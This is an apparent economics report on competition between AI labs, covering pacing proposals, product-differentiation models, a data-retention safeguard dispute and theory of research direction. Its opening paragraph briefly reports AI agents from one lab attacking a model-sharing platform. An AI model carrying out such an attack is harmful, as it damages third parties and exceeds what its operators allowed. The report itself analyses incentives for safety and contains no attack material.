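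Also in July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Amodei cited the attack when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, he proposed that Anthropic give outside evaluators the same access to its models as employees, so that the evaluators could verify its safety practices and report incidents. He also wanted US regulation and, until it came, voluntary cooperation between labs under a government legal waiver.

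Altman replied that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. He also told Fortune that this would be an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to sell shares to the public. Hindustan Times took the remark as partly a dig at Anthropic, which was about to go public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also supported slowing down. Critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead.

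Amodei's call for evaluators is the closest of his proposals to what Fudenberg and Koh recommend, because evaluators could shorten the lag before rivals learn what a lab has built. They would not shorten it if they could report only to the lab or publish only after a release. Amodei also asks for a waiver, because an agreement between competitors to produce less can break competition law.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that pauses while others continue could lose years of work without making the world any safer. In Gan's model, however, one lab in three slowing down lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent, though the lab that slowed would still lose ground. Governments face the same difficulty. Amodei thinks democracies can pace AI only so far, because they see a need to stay ahead of China, and he considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely.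 *Who Can Say No?* counters with the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to admit each other's inspectors to their missile sites.

### What Anthropic told investors about slowing alone

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its precautions may cause its models to improve more slowly than those of rivals that don't restrain themselves similarly. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* also reports that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic alone released nothing for six months, customers could switch to newer models elsewhere, but they could not if every lab did the same. This is the difference between the two cutoffs, and the sales figure suggests that it is large for Anthropic.

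According to thezvi, the prospectus also says that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A firm that believes this has a high α, because each step forward makes the next one easier.

*Safer AI through more powerful models?* in The Business Times reports another of Anthropic's arguments against slowing down. The company's prospectus holds that AI must become more powerful to become safer, although more powerful AI is also more likely to act in dangerous ways. In the model, this would mean that slowing down lowers *g*, the speed of safety. If *g* fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the firms would have to advance at 0.25 to stay at the threshold, and the hazard needed to make slowing down worthwhile would rise from 0.10 to 0.15. How much safety research depends on frontier models is disputed, and Anthropic has a commercial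 interest in the answer.

Anthropic's November decision to delay its next flagship model required a bigger sacrifice than a statement would have. It doesn't necessarily contradict the position in the prospectus, because delaying one model commits a lab to much less than pacing does, and a lab might do it in the hope that its rivals will do the same.

### Whether rivals gained from restraint

If rivals took advantage of another lab's restraint, they should have put more into capability research soon afterwards. Release dates are a poor guide to this because labs plan training runs months ahead, so a model released during a rival's pause was probably in development before the pause began. A regular record of how labs divide their research between safety and capability, like the one Dean and Larsen propose, would be much better, but no lab publishes one.

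Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 145 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 45 percent in the third, according to TechCentral.ie. thezvi attributes the weak quarter to users' dislike of several Claude models, a strong new model from OpenAI, and problems with how one Claude model retained customers' data. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. All of this could have happened without a rival exploiting a pause. Effort diverted to safety could have contributed to the weaker models, but he does not measure this effect.

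A rival that closes the gap during a pause may still be cooperating. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower is supposed to race until it is level with the leader, and cooperation fails only if it then pulls ahead. This will be hard to judge in practice, since there are many followers. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. A leader that paused for that long could expect several of them to catch up, and some of their developers, such as Moonshot in China, are outside the reach of American regulators. Anthropic's delay to its flagship may provide a first test of whether these developers and the other American labs stop once they are level, but it is too recent to have produced a result.

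## How firms choose a place in the market, and when safety sells

In most of the theoretical models so far, labs differ only in how capable and how careful they are. Real labs also choose what kind of product to sell and to whom, which affects how much they lose by slowing down. A bank that prefers one lab's AI for reasons other than ability may stay through a six-month delay, while a customer who sees no other difference between labs will switch to whichever has the newest model.

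### Two firms on a line

In *Stability in Competition* (1929), the economist Harold Hotelling imagined two shops selling the same product on a street, with customers spread evenly along it. The street can stand for anything on which tastes differ. For AI models, it might run from 0, a model that refuses every request that looks risky, to 1, a model that refuses almost nothing. Each user has a favourite point on the line and, if prices are equal, picks the model closest to it.

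Suppose two labs charge the same price and can't change it. Lab A stands at 0.3 and lab B at 0.8, so users to the left of the midpoint, 0.55, choose A and the rest choose B. If A moves to 0.4, the midpoint moves to 0.6. A gains 5 percent of all users and keeps those on its left, because it is still the closer lab to them. B has the same reason to move left, so the labs approach each other until they stand side by side. If they meet at 0.6, the lab on the right has only 40 percent of users and can get almost 60 percent by moving just to the left of its rival. The only equilibrium is for both labs to stand at 0.5, because from any other positions at least one lab can gain by moving.

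*Location Games on Networks* (Fournier and Scarsini, 2018) gives newsstands and pharmacies as examples of shops that compete on location alone because someone else sets their prices. Free chatbots come close to this case, since they all cost the user nothing. When three such firms choose places on a line, there is no equilibrium, because the outer two move inward and take the middle firm's customers until it jumps outside them, and the process repeats. Four firms can settle in pairs, 1/4 and 3/4 of the way along the line.

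### Why firms that set prices move apart

In Hotelling's model, firms choose places and then prices, and he still concluded that they would meet in the middle. In *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (1979), Claude d'Aspremont, Jean Jaskold Gabszewicz and Jacques-François Thisse showed that he was wrong. Hotelling assumed that a user's loss from a poor match rises in proportion to distance. Under that assumption, if the firms are close together, one can take all of the other's customers with a small price cut, so no pair of prices is stable.

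They replaced this cost with one that rises with the square of distance. A user at distance *d* from a product bears a cost of *t* × *d*², where *t* measures how much users mind a poor match. With this change, stable prices exist wherever the firms locate, and the firms move as far apart as they can.

A lab that moves towards its rival still wins users, but it also makes the two products closer substitutes, so both labs have to cut their prices. The table shows the result for lab A when lab B stays at 1 and every user buys from one of them. Price is the amount charged above the cost of serving a user, and profit is an average over all users in the market.

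| A's position | A's share of users | A's price | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00*t* | 0.50*t* |
| 0.25 | 54% | 0.81*t* | 0.44*t* |
| 0.5 | 58% | 0.58*t* | 0.34*t* |

A wins more users by moving inwards but earns less, and this is true wherever B stands.

Anthropic's history fits this account to some extent. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put the company ahead of OpenAI and xAI in June and credited its lead largely to an early focus on business customers, when OpenAI was best known for a consumer chatbot. But the labs haven't moved to opposite ends of the line, since OpenAI also sells to businesses and Anthropic also offers a free chatbot. A lab's move is also harder to interpret than a shop's, because the line treats users' tastes as fixed, an assumption that a later section drops.

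### What users lose at the middle and at the ends

Suppose that both labs stand at the centre. The nearest user is at distance 0, the furthest at 1/2, and the rest are evenly spread between. If one lab stands at each end and every user picks the nearer one, the distances again run evenly from 0 to 1/2. The average of *d*² over distances spread evenly from 0 to *D* is *D*²/3, so the average cost of a poor match is the same in both cases:

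*t* × (1/2)² / 3 = *t*/12.

The best positions are 1/4 and 3/4. No user is then further than 1/4 from a lab, and the average cost is

*t* × (1/4)² / 3 = *t*/48.

The waste is therefore the same, *t*/16 per user, whether both labs are in the middle of the market or at opposite ends. A regulator who sees two labs offering almost identical products can't conclude that making them as different as possible would serve users better.

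Users do care which of the two arrangements they get, because prices differ. With the labs at the ends, each user pays *t* above cost, twelve times the average cost of the poor match. This markup passes from users to labs, so it isn't waste in the sense used here, but it explains why the labs choose the ends. If they were both in the middle and could change their prices, they would undercut each other until neither made a profit.

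Having more firms helps, but it does not guarantee the best outcome for users. Fournier and Scarsini prove that, when prices are fixed and there are many firms, users travel at most about twice as far in the worst equilibrium as they would if a planner placed the firms. In the best equilibrium, they travel hardly any further than under the planner.

### Taste and quality

Users on the line disagree about which product is best. In *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982), Avner Shaked and John Sutton studied products that all buyers rank in the same order, though some buyers can pay more for higher quality. They found that two firms will choose different qualities, because firms with equal qualities would compete away their profits.

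This can leave a product less safe than it could be at no extra cost. In an illustration simpler than their model, suppose that a lab can choose any safety level from 0 to 1 and that all levels cost the same. All users prefer more safety, but the amount they would pay for full safety varies evenly from 0 to 1. Lab A chooses level 1. If lab B also chooses 1, users buy whichever product is cheaper, and the labs undercut each other until neither makes a profit. B earns the most by choosing 4/7, or about 0.57. A then charges 0.25 and serves 58 percent of users, while B charges 0.07 and serves 29 percent. The others buy nothing. B's profit is only a seventh of A's, but B would make no profit by matching A.

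If the labs' models also differed in other ways, the labs would keep some profit even if they were equally safe, so B would have less reason to hold back. The example also assumes that buyers agree on what makes a model better, which is true of only some safety work. Every customer prefers a model that doesn't delete their files or leak their data, but how cautiously a model should treat borderline requests is mostly a matter of taste. A security researcher may want a model to write attack code to test software for weaknesses, while a school won't. Other safety work, such as preventing a stranger from using the same model to build a weapon, mostly protects people who aren't customers.

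A lab can serve customers with different tastes more cheaply than a shop can open a second branch. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, but Mythos, whose safeguards allow for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, is available only through programmes for approved users.

### When a buyer would switch for safety

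Go back to two labs at the ends of the line with equal, fixed prices. Lab A adds a safeguard that is worth *w* to each user, but only a fraction *f* of users can tell that it is there. Those users now prefer A up to the point 1/2 + *w*/(2*t*), while everyone else still splits at the middle. A's share of the market becomes

1/2 + *f* × *w* / (2*t*).

If *w* is 0.2*t* and half of the users can tell, A gains 5 percentage points of market share. A gains nothing if no users can tell, however valuable the safeguard is, or if all of them can tell but the safeguard protects only other people. If the safeguard is a nuisance to customers, *w* is negative and A loses share. In that case *f*, the fraction of users who can tell, is likely to be high, because users notice a refused request much more readily than an attack that the safeguard prevented.

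Lab B can respond by adding the same safeguard. The labs then split the market evenly again, both have paid for the safeguard, and users keep the benefit. Competition pushes both labs towards this kind of safety just as it pushed them towards speed in the two-lab table, and both might prefer an agreement not to offer it. When such work pays for itself, the fraction *b* that customers gave back in the modified 2013 race model is high.

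The recommendations in CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) match the two terms of the formula fairly well. Requiring labs to disclose more would raise *f*, because buyers and investors could see more of what they were getting. Clear legal liability and a market for AI insurance would raise *w*, if a business that used an unsafe model had to pay for more of the harm. CNAS also wants governments to use their own purchases to reward safety. But CNAS didn't measure how much safety any group of buyers demands. Its view that businesses and governments are more cautious than consumers is based on desk research and dozens of confidential interviews. It presents its analysis as a way of thinking through scenarios.

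*f* may be close to zero for the gravest risks. Anthropic told investors that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate, or that it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, and customers know less about the model than Anthropic does.

Buyers who can't inspect a model may rely on the lab's reputation, which the lab can build through publicity as well as research. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, accuses Anthropic of having used a "veneer of safety" as marketing. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she also argues that the company has worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. Her second complaint describes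 the opposite of what the formula predicts, since customers notice ordinary errors. Either Anthropic's leaders care about things that don't affect sales, or talking about catastrophe helps sales.

### Large incumbents and newcomers

A lab's size may also affect how much its safety matters to its business. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models how much training data a newcomer needs to catch up with an established company. It assumes that the established company must meet a stricter safety standard to avoid damaging its reputation. The paper's reasons are that rules often apply only to models trained with a lot of compute, and that the public is more likely to discover the failures of a model that millions of people use.

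In the model, each company labels some of its training examples with the most useful answer and the rest with the safest one. Labeling more examples for safety makes the company's AI safer but less useful. The established company's safety labels therefore limit how useful its AI can become, even with infinite data. The newcomer can overtake it by labeling a larger share of its own examples for usefulness.

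A newcomer can need much less data to compete when the established company devotes more of its own data to safety. Suppose the established company has unlimited data and the newcomer has no safety standard to meet. If the established company labels 20 percent of its data for safety, its loss of usefulness is 0.2², or 0.04, on a scale where 1 is the loss from training for safety alone. At 30 percent, the loss is 0.09. Jagadeesan and colleagues use an existing estimate for language models, under which the newcomer's error is inversely proportional to its data raised to the power 0.34. The newcomer then needs about one-eleventh as much data to match the established company at 30 percent as at 20 percent.

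The established company can't easily regain its lead by collecting more data. While both companies are small, the newcomer needs about as much data as its rival. Once the established company is larger, if it collects ten times as much data, the newcomer needs only about 5.6 times as much as before to keep up, and eventually it needs no additional data. Stricter standards for the newcomer restore the barrier to entry, because each time the difference between the two companies' limits on usefulness halves, the newcomer needs about 8 times as much data, or about 15 times as much once the difference is small.

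A government that watches only the largest labs would therefore make the market easier to enter. It would also help companies that win customers partly by being less safe, which Jagadeesan and colleagues describe as a race to the bottom for safety. If they are right, Anthropic's warning that an incident at any lab could damage the whole industry applies especially to small labs, which have less to lose.

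However, the model assumes that large companies face stronger pressure and that every user picks the most useful product. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that users care about different tasks, so a newcomer might instead enter by specialising. They also don't ask whether the newcomer survives. If it succeeds, it becomes large and attracts the same scrutiny. Some customers may even put more pressure on a newcomer, since a bank may want a long track record that a new lab doesn't have.

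### A safeguard that customers disliked

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with the unpopular condition that it would store every customer's prompts and the models' answers for at least 30 days. Some business customers had zero data retention contracts, under which Anthropic stored nothing, but according to Anthropic's help pages this arrangement was not available with these models.

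Anthropic wanted the data because some attacks show up only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Neither request is alarming by itself. Catching this person mostly benefits the company under attack, but collecting the data inconveniences every customer who has to hand it over. In the formula, *w* was negative for most buyers, and they could all see the safeguard.

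Anthropic wrote in a risk report that its data retention rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Competitors did not follow. In August OpenAI confirmed that approved business customers could use its most capable models with zero retention, and it previewed a system for spotting misuse across many requests without its staff reading them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule, but it gives no number. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles whose answers it keeps private, declined to run its verified tests on the model because it did not want to expose them.

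Less than a month after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. An early version followed on 23 November, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Customers must still keep the data for 30 days, but they can keep it in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored data and alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it finds signs of an attack, but Anthropic can't see the data.

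Anthropic appears to have given up a safeguard because a rival wouldn't match it, but the new design may keep most of the protection. If a thief has stolen a customer's password, the customer has good reason to act on the alert. The protection is weaker if the attacker is the customer itself, or an employee senior enough to ignore the alert, because no Anthropic employee can read the conversations and check. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could also use the models with zero retention, although Anthropic had called retention essential for catching sophisticated attacks. These customers were established businesses, so the extra danger may have been small, but outsiders can't measure it. Neither company has published an independent audit of its design.

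Anthropic's lost sales are also hard to measure. The retention rule was only one of the reasons thezvi gave for Anthropic's weak third quarter, and all of them applied at about the same time. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that Anthropic had not applied the rule to its latest Opus model, so some customers who disliked the rule could have moved to another Claude model rather than to a rival. Since Anthropic's revenue comes largely from usage, a business could also have spent less by using Fable less, without cancelling anything.

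### What business buyers asked for

Anthropic claims that the market will reward reliable and trustworthy systems, partly because businesses want models they can control. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives some support for this. Anthropic says it worked with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. They asked to keep the data in their own accounts, control who could read it, have logs that auditors could check, and have their own staff review any warning. One told Anthropic that the safeguards let it use AI in sensitive parts of its business where it couldn't before, so better control led directly to more sales to that customer.

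Anthropic chose which comments to publish, so they aren't good evidence of how common this was. They are better evidence of what these customers wanted, which was safety that protected their own data and satisfied their own regulators. According to Anthropic, customers generally understood why it wanted to monitor for misuse, but many found the original terms difficult to accept. Anthropic doesn't charge for the new system, and customers pay only their cloud provider for storage, so there is no price to indicate how much they value it. Fable 5.1 came with changes in response to complaints about price, data retention and safeguards, the last two of which Anthropic had introduced for safety.

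The case also weakens the argument that newcomers benefit from looser standards. The new system works through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and Anthropic designed it with people from a quarter of the hundred largest American companies. A small lab would struggle to get so many large companies to take part. If large businesses come to expect such a system, safety requirements will protect the established labs in that part of the market, even if they make entry easier elsewhere.

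In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of Defense labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to Politico, as cited in Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, the label followed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its tools in certain offensive operations. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it might lose material revenue as a result.

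Government buyers may well be cautious, as CNAS expects, about models that fail or leak secrets. They have less reason to want limits on what they may do with a model, because those limits protect other people. A government also has more ways to punish a supplier than an ordinary customer does. In June the Department of Commerce restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. A lab that sells to governments has to consider whether a safeguard will lose it a contract or antagonize its regulator.

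## How labs choose research problems

After a lab decides what to sell and to whom, it still has to choose which problems its researchers will work on. Labs with quite different customers may all try to make models write better code, while none tries to find out whether a model is hiding its aims. Economists developed most of the theory of this choice for patent races and academic science, so it applies to AI labs by analogy.

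### Two labs and three problems

Suppose two labs can each work on one problem. Each lab solves its problem with probability one half, whatever the other lab does. If both solve the same problem, each is equally likely to be first, so each expects half the reward.

Suppose two labs each choose between two problems. Solving problem A, a commercial problem, earns the solver 100, and for simplicity this is also the solution's total value to the world. Solving problem S, a safety problem, is worth 120 to the world, but the solver's capture share is one third, so it earns only 40. If both labs work on A, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one solves it, so the total expected value is 75 and each lab expects 37.5. A lab that moved to S would have a 50 percent chance of earning 40, for an expected 20, so neither moves. If one lab worked on each problem, the total expected value would be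 110.

If there is a second commercial problem, B, worth 80 to the lab that solves it, the labs work on different problems. A lab whose rival is working on A expects 40 from working on B and 37.5 from also working on A.

| First lab, second lab | First lab expects | Second lab expects | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
| A, B | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| A, S | 50 | 20 | 110 |

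The split ends the duplication and raises the total from 75 to 90, but nobody works on S, even though an outsider might think the labs had divided the work sensibly. The second lab would prefer S to B only if it expected more than 40 from S, which means keeping more than 80 of the 120, a capture share above two thirds. When A and S were the only problems, 62.5 percent would have been enough, so a new commercial opportunity makes it harder to get a lab to work on the safety problem.

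Adding labs draws surprisingly little effort to S. A third lab would join the first on A, where it expects 37.5, and a fourth would join the second on B. The eighth lab is the first to prefer S to the commercial problems, when four labs are already working on A and three on B. The fourth lab on A adds only 6.25 to the total expected value, whereas it would add 60 by working on S.

A real lab can spread its researchers over many problems, and it may work on S because its leaders care about that problem. The example is best used to predict where a lab that cares only about commercial return will assign its next team.

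### Crowding into valuable problems

Labs can choose problems badly even when whoever solves a problem captures the full value of the solution. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) assume full capture to set aside the distortion that affects S. They also assume a fixed pool of researchers, so the total amount of research can't be wrong, but some problems can get too much of it and others too little.

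Their result arises because a newcomer receives more than it adds. The second lab on A raises the chance of a solution from 50 to 75 percent, which adds 25 to the total. But it expects to receive 37.5, because it takes 12.5 from the first lab, an effect called business stealing. A lab will join its rival on A whenever the best alternative is worth less than 75, although doubling up gives the highest total only if the alternative is worth less than 50. Nobody would work on a problem worth 60, even though the total would be higher if one of the labs switched to it.

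The capture share alone explains why neither lab chooses S in the example. If the solver of S kept all 120, one lab would choose S and the other would choose A, which is the best possible outcome. A policy aimed only at this kind of crowding would therefore leave S neglected.

Hopenhayn and Squintani think that crowding does more damage over time. A problem that nobody solves this year will still be there next year, so there is less need to hurry than competing researchers think. In one of their examples, two researchers have two periods to work on two problems, worth 3 and 1. One researcher working alone solves a problem with probability 3/8, and two working together solve it with probability 1/2. With only one period, putting both on the valuable problem would be as good as splitting them up. With two periods, splitting them at first is slightly better (an expected total of 2.55 instead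 of 2.50), because the valuable problem will probably still be available later. Competing researchers both start on the valuable problem anyway, since each would get only half of the benefit of leaving it for later.

Crowding also wastes effort when researchers have to retrain or re-equip before changing problems. When one of them solves a problem, all the others working on it have to retrain or re-equip to move to another one, and a newcomer doesn't take this into account.

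The size of the loss is uncertain. In a rough calculation for the case where each researcher chooses only once, the best allocation is worth at most about 20 percent more than the competitive one. Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that the losses can be much larger when researchers move on to new problems. In that version of the model, newcomers crowd into the best problems until those are no more rewarding than the rest, so the whole research effort is worth only as much as if everyone worked on the least valuable problem that anyone chooses to solve. But competition produces the best allocation if extra researchers never get in each other's way and can change problems freely, because competing researchers then all work on the most valuable problem until someone solves it, as they should.

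A "hot" problem, in this sense, is one with a high expected return per researcher, so an easy problem of modest value can also be hot. Labs order most of their compute well in advance, so it is fair to describe them as having a fixed pool of resources in the short run.

### Taking the quicker result

*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) combines two reasons firms choose the wrong projects. Firms race for easy inventions of lower value, and they work on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value. According to Hopenhayn and Squintani, researchers in this model can switch projects for free and never duplicate one another's work, so neither distortion comes from crowding.

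An example, not taken from the paper, shows how a race can lead labs to choose the easier invention. Two labs want to build a safeguard that business customers will pay for. A quick version takes one year and is worth 60, and a better version takes two years and is worth 100. Customers install whichever arrives first and don't replace it. If both labs aim for the better version, each expects 50. But if one switches to the quick version, it gets 60 and its rival gets nothing. Both labs therefore build the quick version and expect 30 each, and customers get a safeguard worth 60 instead of 100.

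Doubling the reward for every safeguard would not help, because a lab would still get 120 for being quick and only an expected 100 for being thorough. A regulator would have to reduce the reward for the quick version below 50, and it would need to know the value of a safeguard that nobody had built to work out that figure. Bryan and Lemus argue more generally that a policy can correct the direction of research only if it takes account of inventions that firms could have made but didn't. Ordinary patents and prizes don't do this. According to another version of the paper's abstract, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), patents and prizes may even leave society worse off than no policy at all.

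Whoever sets a prize for solving problem S also has to know what the labs could earn elsewhere, and labs that hope to win it have a reason to exaggerate those earnings. The solver already keeps 40, so a prize of slightly more than 40 would get the second lab to switch from B to S. If B became worth 100, the prize would have to exceed 60.

In *Distorted Innovation*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu argues that differences in markups (how far firms can price products above cost) can also steer research towards the wrong technologies, as can benefits and harms that fall on outsiders. He finds evidence consistent with this in several fields, though his estimate of the size of the distortion relies on rough figures. Both problems would apply to a solution to S if customers won't pay a lab extra for it and most of its benefit goes to other people.

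### Choosing the same method

Labs that work on the same problem can still use different methods. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987), Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin concluded that competing firms tend to pick projects that are too similar. Firms that use similar methods tend to succeed or fail together. If one firm switches to a different method, it becomes more likely that at least one of them succeeds, but much of the benefit goes to its rival, which now has to share the reward less often.

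Suppose two labs attack the same problem, and solving it brings a reward of 100, split equally if both succeed. Both use an established method that has a 50 percent chance of working, and it works for both labs or for neither, so each lab's expected reward is 25. If one lab switched to an unrelated method with a 30 percent chance of working, the chance of a solution would rise from 50 to 65 percent. The lab that switched would get 100 if only its own method worked and 50 if both methods did, for an expected reward of 22.5. Its rival's expected reward would rise to 42.5. Because switching would lower its own expected reward, the lab stays with the established method.

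In this example, a lab will try an unrelated method only if its chance of working is above one third, even though any chance would make it worth trying for everyone combined. When several labs rely on the same technique to make their models behave as intended, such as training on human feedback, a flaw in the technique may affect all of them, and no single lab gets the full benefit of looking for an alternative.

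### How the number of firms affects variety

Having more firms may increase the variety of research methods they try. Igor Letina examined this in a 2016 paper, which assumes that there are many possible ways to produce an innovation but only one works. Nobody knows in advance which one, and some cost more to try than others. Letina found that mergers reduce the variety of approaches that firms try. *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2024) uses the same framework.

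In an invented example, ten methods are equally likely to be the right one, and trying them costs 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. A firm that alone has the innovation gains 85, of which 20 comes from its rival's business, so the rival loses 20. If both firms have it, competition removes most of the benefit and each gains only 5. Matching a rival is therefore worth 25, the difference between gaining 5 and losing 20. Because each method has a one in ten chance of working, a firm will pay up to 8.5 to try a method its rival is ignoring, but only up to 2.5 to try one its rival is also trying. If the firms merge, they gain 65 from the innovation, because they no longer take business from each other, so they will pay up to 6.5 to try a method.

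| | Methods tried | Methods tried twice | Total spending | Chance of finding the right method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing firms | 8 | 2 | 39 | 80% |
| One merged firm | 6 | 0 | 21 | 60% |

Competition therefore increases both the variety and the duplication of research. This assumes that a firm with a new product takes customers from its rival, and that the extra reward makes it worth trying expensive methods that a merged firm would ignore. In the earlier models, this business stealing made firms move too fast, but here it leads them to try methods that raise the chance of a solution. If safety research wins few customers from rivals, competition will do less to broaden it.

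Two firms can share research and still compete for customers. Brunner and colleagues find that such a joint venture makes an innovation more likely when competition between the firms is weak, so that neither gains much by having the innovation to itself, or when extra funds are expensive. The partners stop paying twice for the same method and can use the savings to try more methods, so they may become more likely to succeed while spending less in total. The limited resource can be researchers' time or laboratory capacity instead of money, so the model is relevant to labs that must pay more for compute at short notice.

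Safety problems probably fit the first of these situations better than commercial ones, because a lab gains little from being the only one that can detect hidden aims if customers can't tell. But avoiding duplication is not enough to get a team working on S. If the two labs in the earlier example combined their research and together kept a third of the value of S, they would put one team on A and the other on B. They would choose S over B only if they kept more than two thirds of its value, the same share a single lab would need.

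A joint venture does help if each partner benefits from a solution, whoever finds it. Suppose each lab keeps a third of the value of S even if the other solves it, perhaps because a scandal at either would hurt both. Together they would keep two thirds, which makes S exactly as attractive as B. If a third lab like them joined the venture, S would become its best problem. Because an accident at any one lab would hurt them all, each has a reason to leave safety spending to the others, but they also have a reason to fund it jointly.

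Brunner and colleagues also point to evidence that joint research between competitors can lead them to collude on what they sell. Under a 1993 US law, joint research between competitors is not automatically illegal, and courts should weigh its benefits against its harms. Labs would therefore probably need less legal protection to share safety research than to agree to slow down, for which Amodei wanted a government waiver.

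### When duplication is useful

Two labs working on the same problem are not always wasting effort. If each solves a problem of value *V* with probability *p*, and independently, a second lab adds *p*(1 − *p*)*V* to the expected total. On another problem of value *Z* that nobody is working on, it would add *pZ*. Doubling up is therefore better when

*Z* < (1 − *p*)*V*.

If *p* is one half, doubling up is better only if the other problem is worth less than half as much. On a hard problem, where *p* is only 10 percent, doubling up is better unless the other problem is worth at least 90 percent as much, because the first lab will probably fail and the second lab's work will seldom be redundant. On an easy problem, where *p* is 90 percent, the second lab's work will usually be redundant, so doubling up makes sense only if the other problem is worth less than a tenth as much.

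This kind of insurance works only if the two labs' failures are largely independent. In the example with the established method, where both labs always failed together, the second lab added nothing. Two labs that use different methods on the same safety problem protect each other against a flaw in either method, even though they may appear to be duplicating work. The formula also omits the possibility that the second lab finds a better solution, or that the labs learn something by comparing their answers.

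Independent checks are useful in safety research because, unlike in the examples so far, a lab can think it has solved its problem when it hasn't. Suppose a test wrongly clears one in five dangerous models. If a second lab tests the same models with an unrelated, equally reliable method, both tests will clear one dangerous model in 25. If the second test shares enough of the first one's weaknesses to miss half of the models that the first one missed, the figure is one in ten. Either way, a small amount of repeated work greatly reduces the number of dangerous models cleared. But the second lab has no new discovery to sell, and much of the benefit goes to the first lab's customers and the public. Checking another lab's result therefore has the same low capture share as S, so labs are likely to do too little of it.

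Duplication can also save time. In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016), Bergstrom, Foster and Song model scientists deciding whether to drop their ordinary work and race for one important discovery. Each entrant gives up a fixed amount, and only the first to succeed wins the prize. If time is measured in years, the strongest scientist in their example would take six months on average to solve the problem alone, with an expected payoff of 11. A second scientist with half as much capacity enters because she expects to gain 1. Her entry cuts the expected time to four months but lowers the combined payoff from 11 to 7. Whether it is wasteful depends on how much the two months saved are worth to everyone else, which neither scientist considers. The race can therefore attract too few people as well as too many.

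Bergstrom and colleagues also find that sharing partial results doesn't always speed up a discovery. If scientists can publish each step separately, some will collect credit for the easy steps and leave, although they would have stayed to the end if only a full solution counted. A problem can then take longer to solve because its strongest researchers have gone. Labs that publish promising early work on a safety problem could similarly lead their rivals to leave it, although publication also lets others continue the work.

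### What racing does to the quality of science

The most detailed evidence of how competition affects research comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. There is no comparable measurement inside AI labs. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which most journals and funders have required scientists to submit their results since the late 1990s. The archive is unusually good for studying research quality because its software scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, and the scientists can't change the scores. Quality here means how carefully a team did the work, regardless of the protein's importance.

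Hill and Stein begin with a model in which scientists choose how much to invest in starting a project and how long to work on it before publishing. Working longer improves the result but increases the risk that a rival publishes first. Important projects attract more scientists, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work.

To test this, they estimated how promising each protein had looked before anyone solved its structure. They predicted how many citations each structure would receive, using features that scientists could see in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in citation rankings. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th. Their main sample contained 20,434 structures.

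Scientists in ordinary university and company labs were more likely to be in a race when a protein was promising. About 6 percent of the less promising structures involved a race, and the share was nearly 4 percentage points higher for the promising ones. The promising structures were also finished sooner and were of lower quality.

Important proteins may be harder to work on, but adjusting for their size and complexity reduced the gap in quality by only about a tenth. A more persuasive check uses government-funded structural genomics groups, which had less reason to race. They set out to map as many kinds of protein as possible and published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, against 83 percent for other labs. If promising proteins were harder for everyone, these groups should have shown the same decline in quality as other labs. They showed a smaller one, so Hill and Stein attribute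 the difference to competition.

| Promising compared with less promising proteins | Time from collecting data to submission | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary labs | about 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| Projects led by the same scientist | about 1.5 months shorter (not statistically significant) | 0.5 lower |
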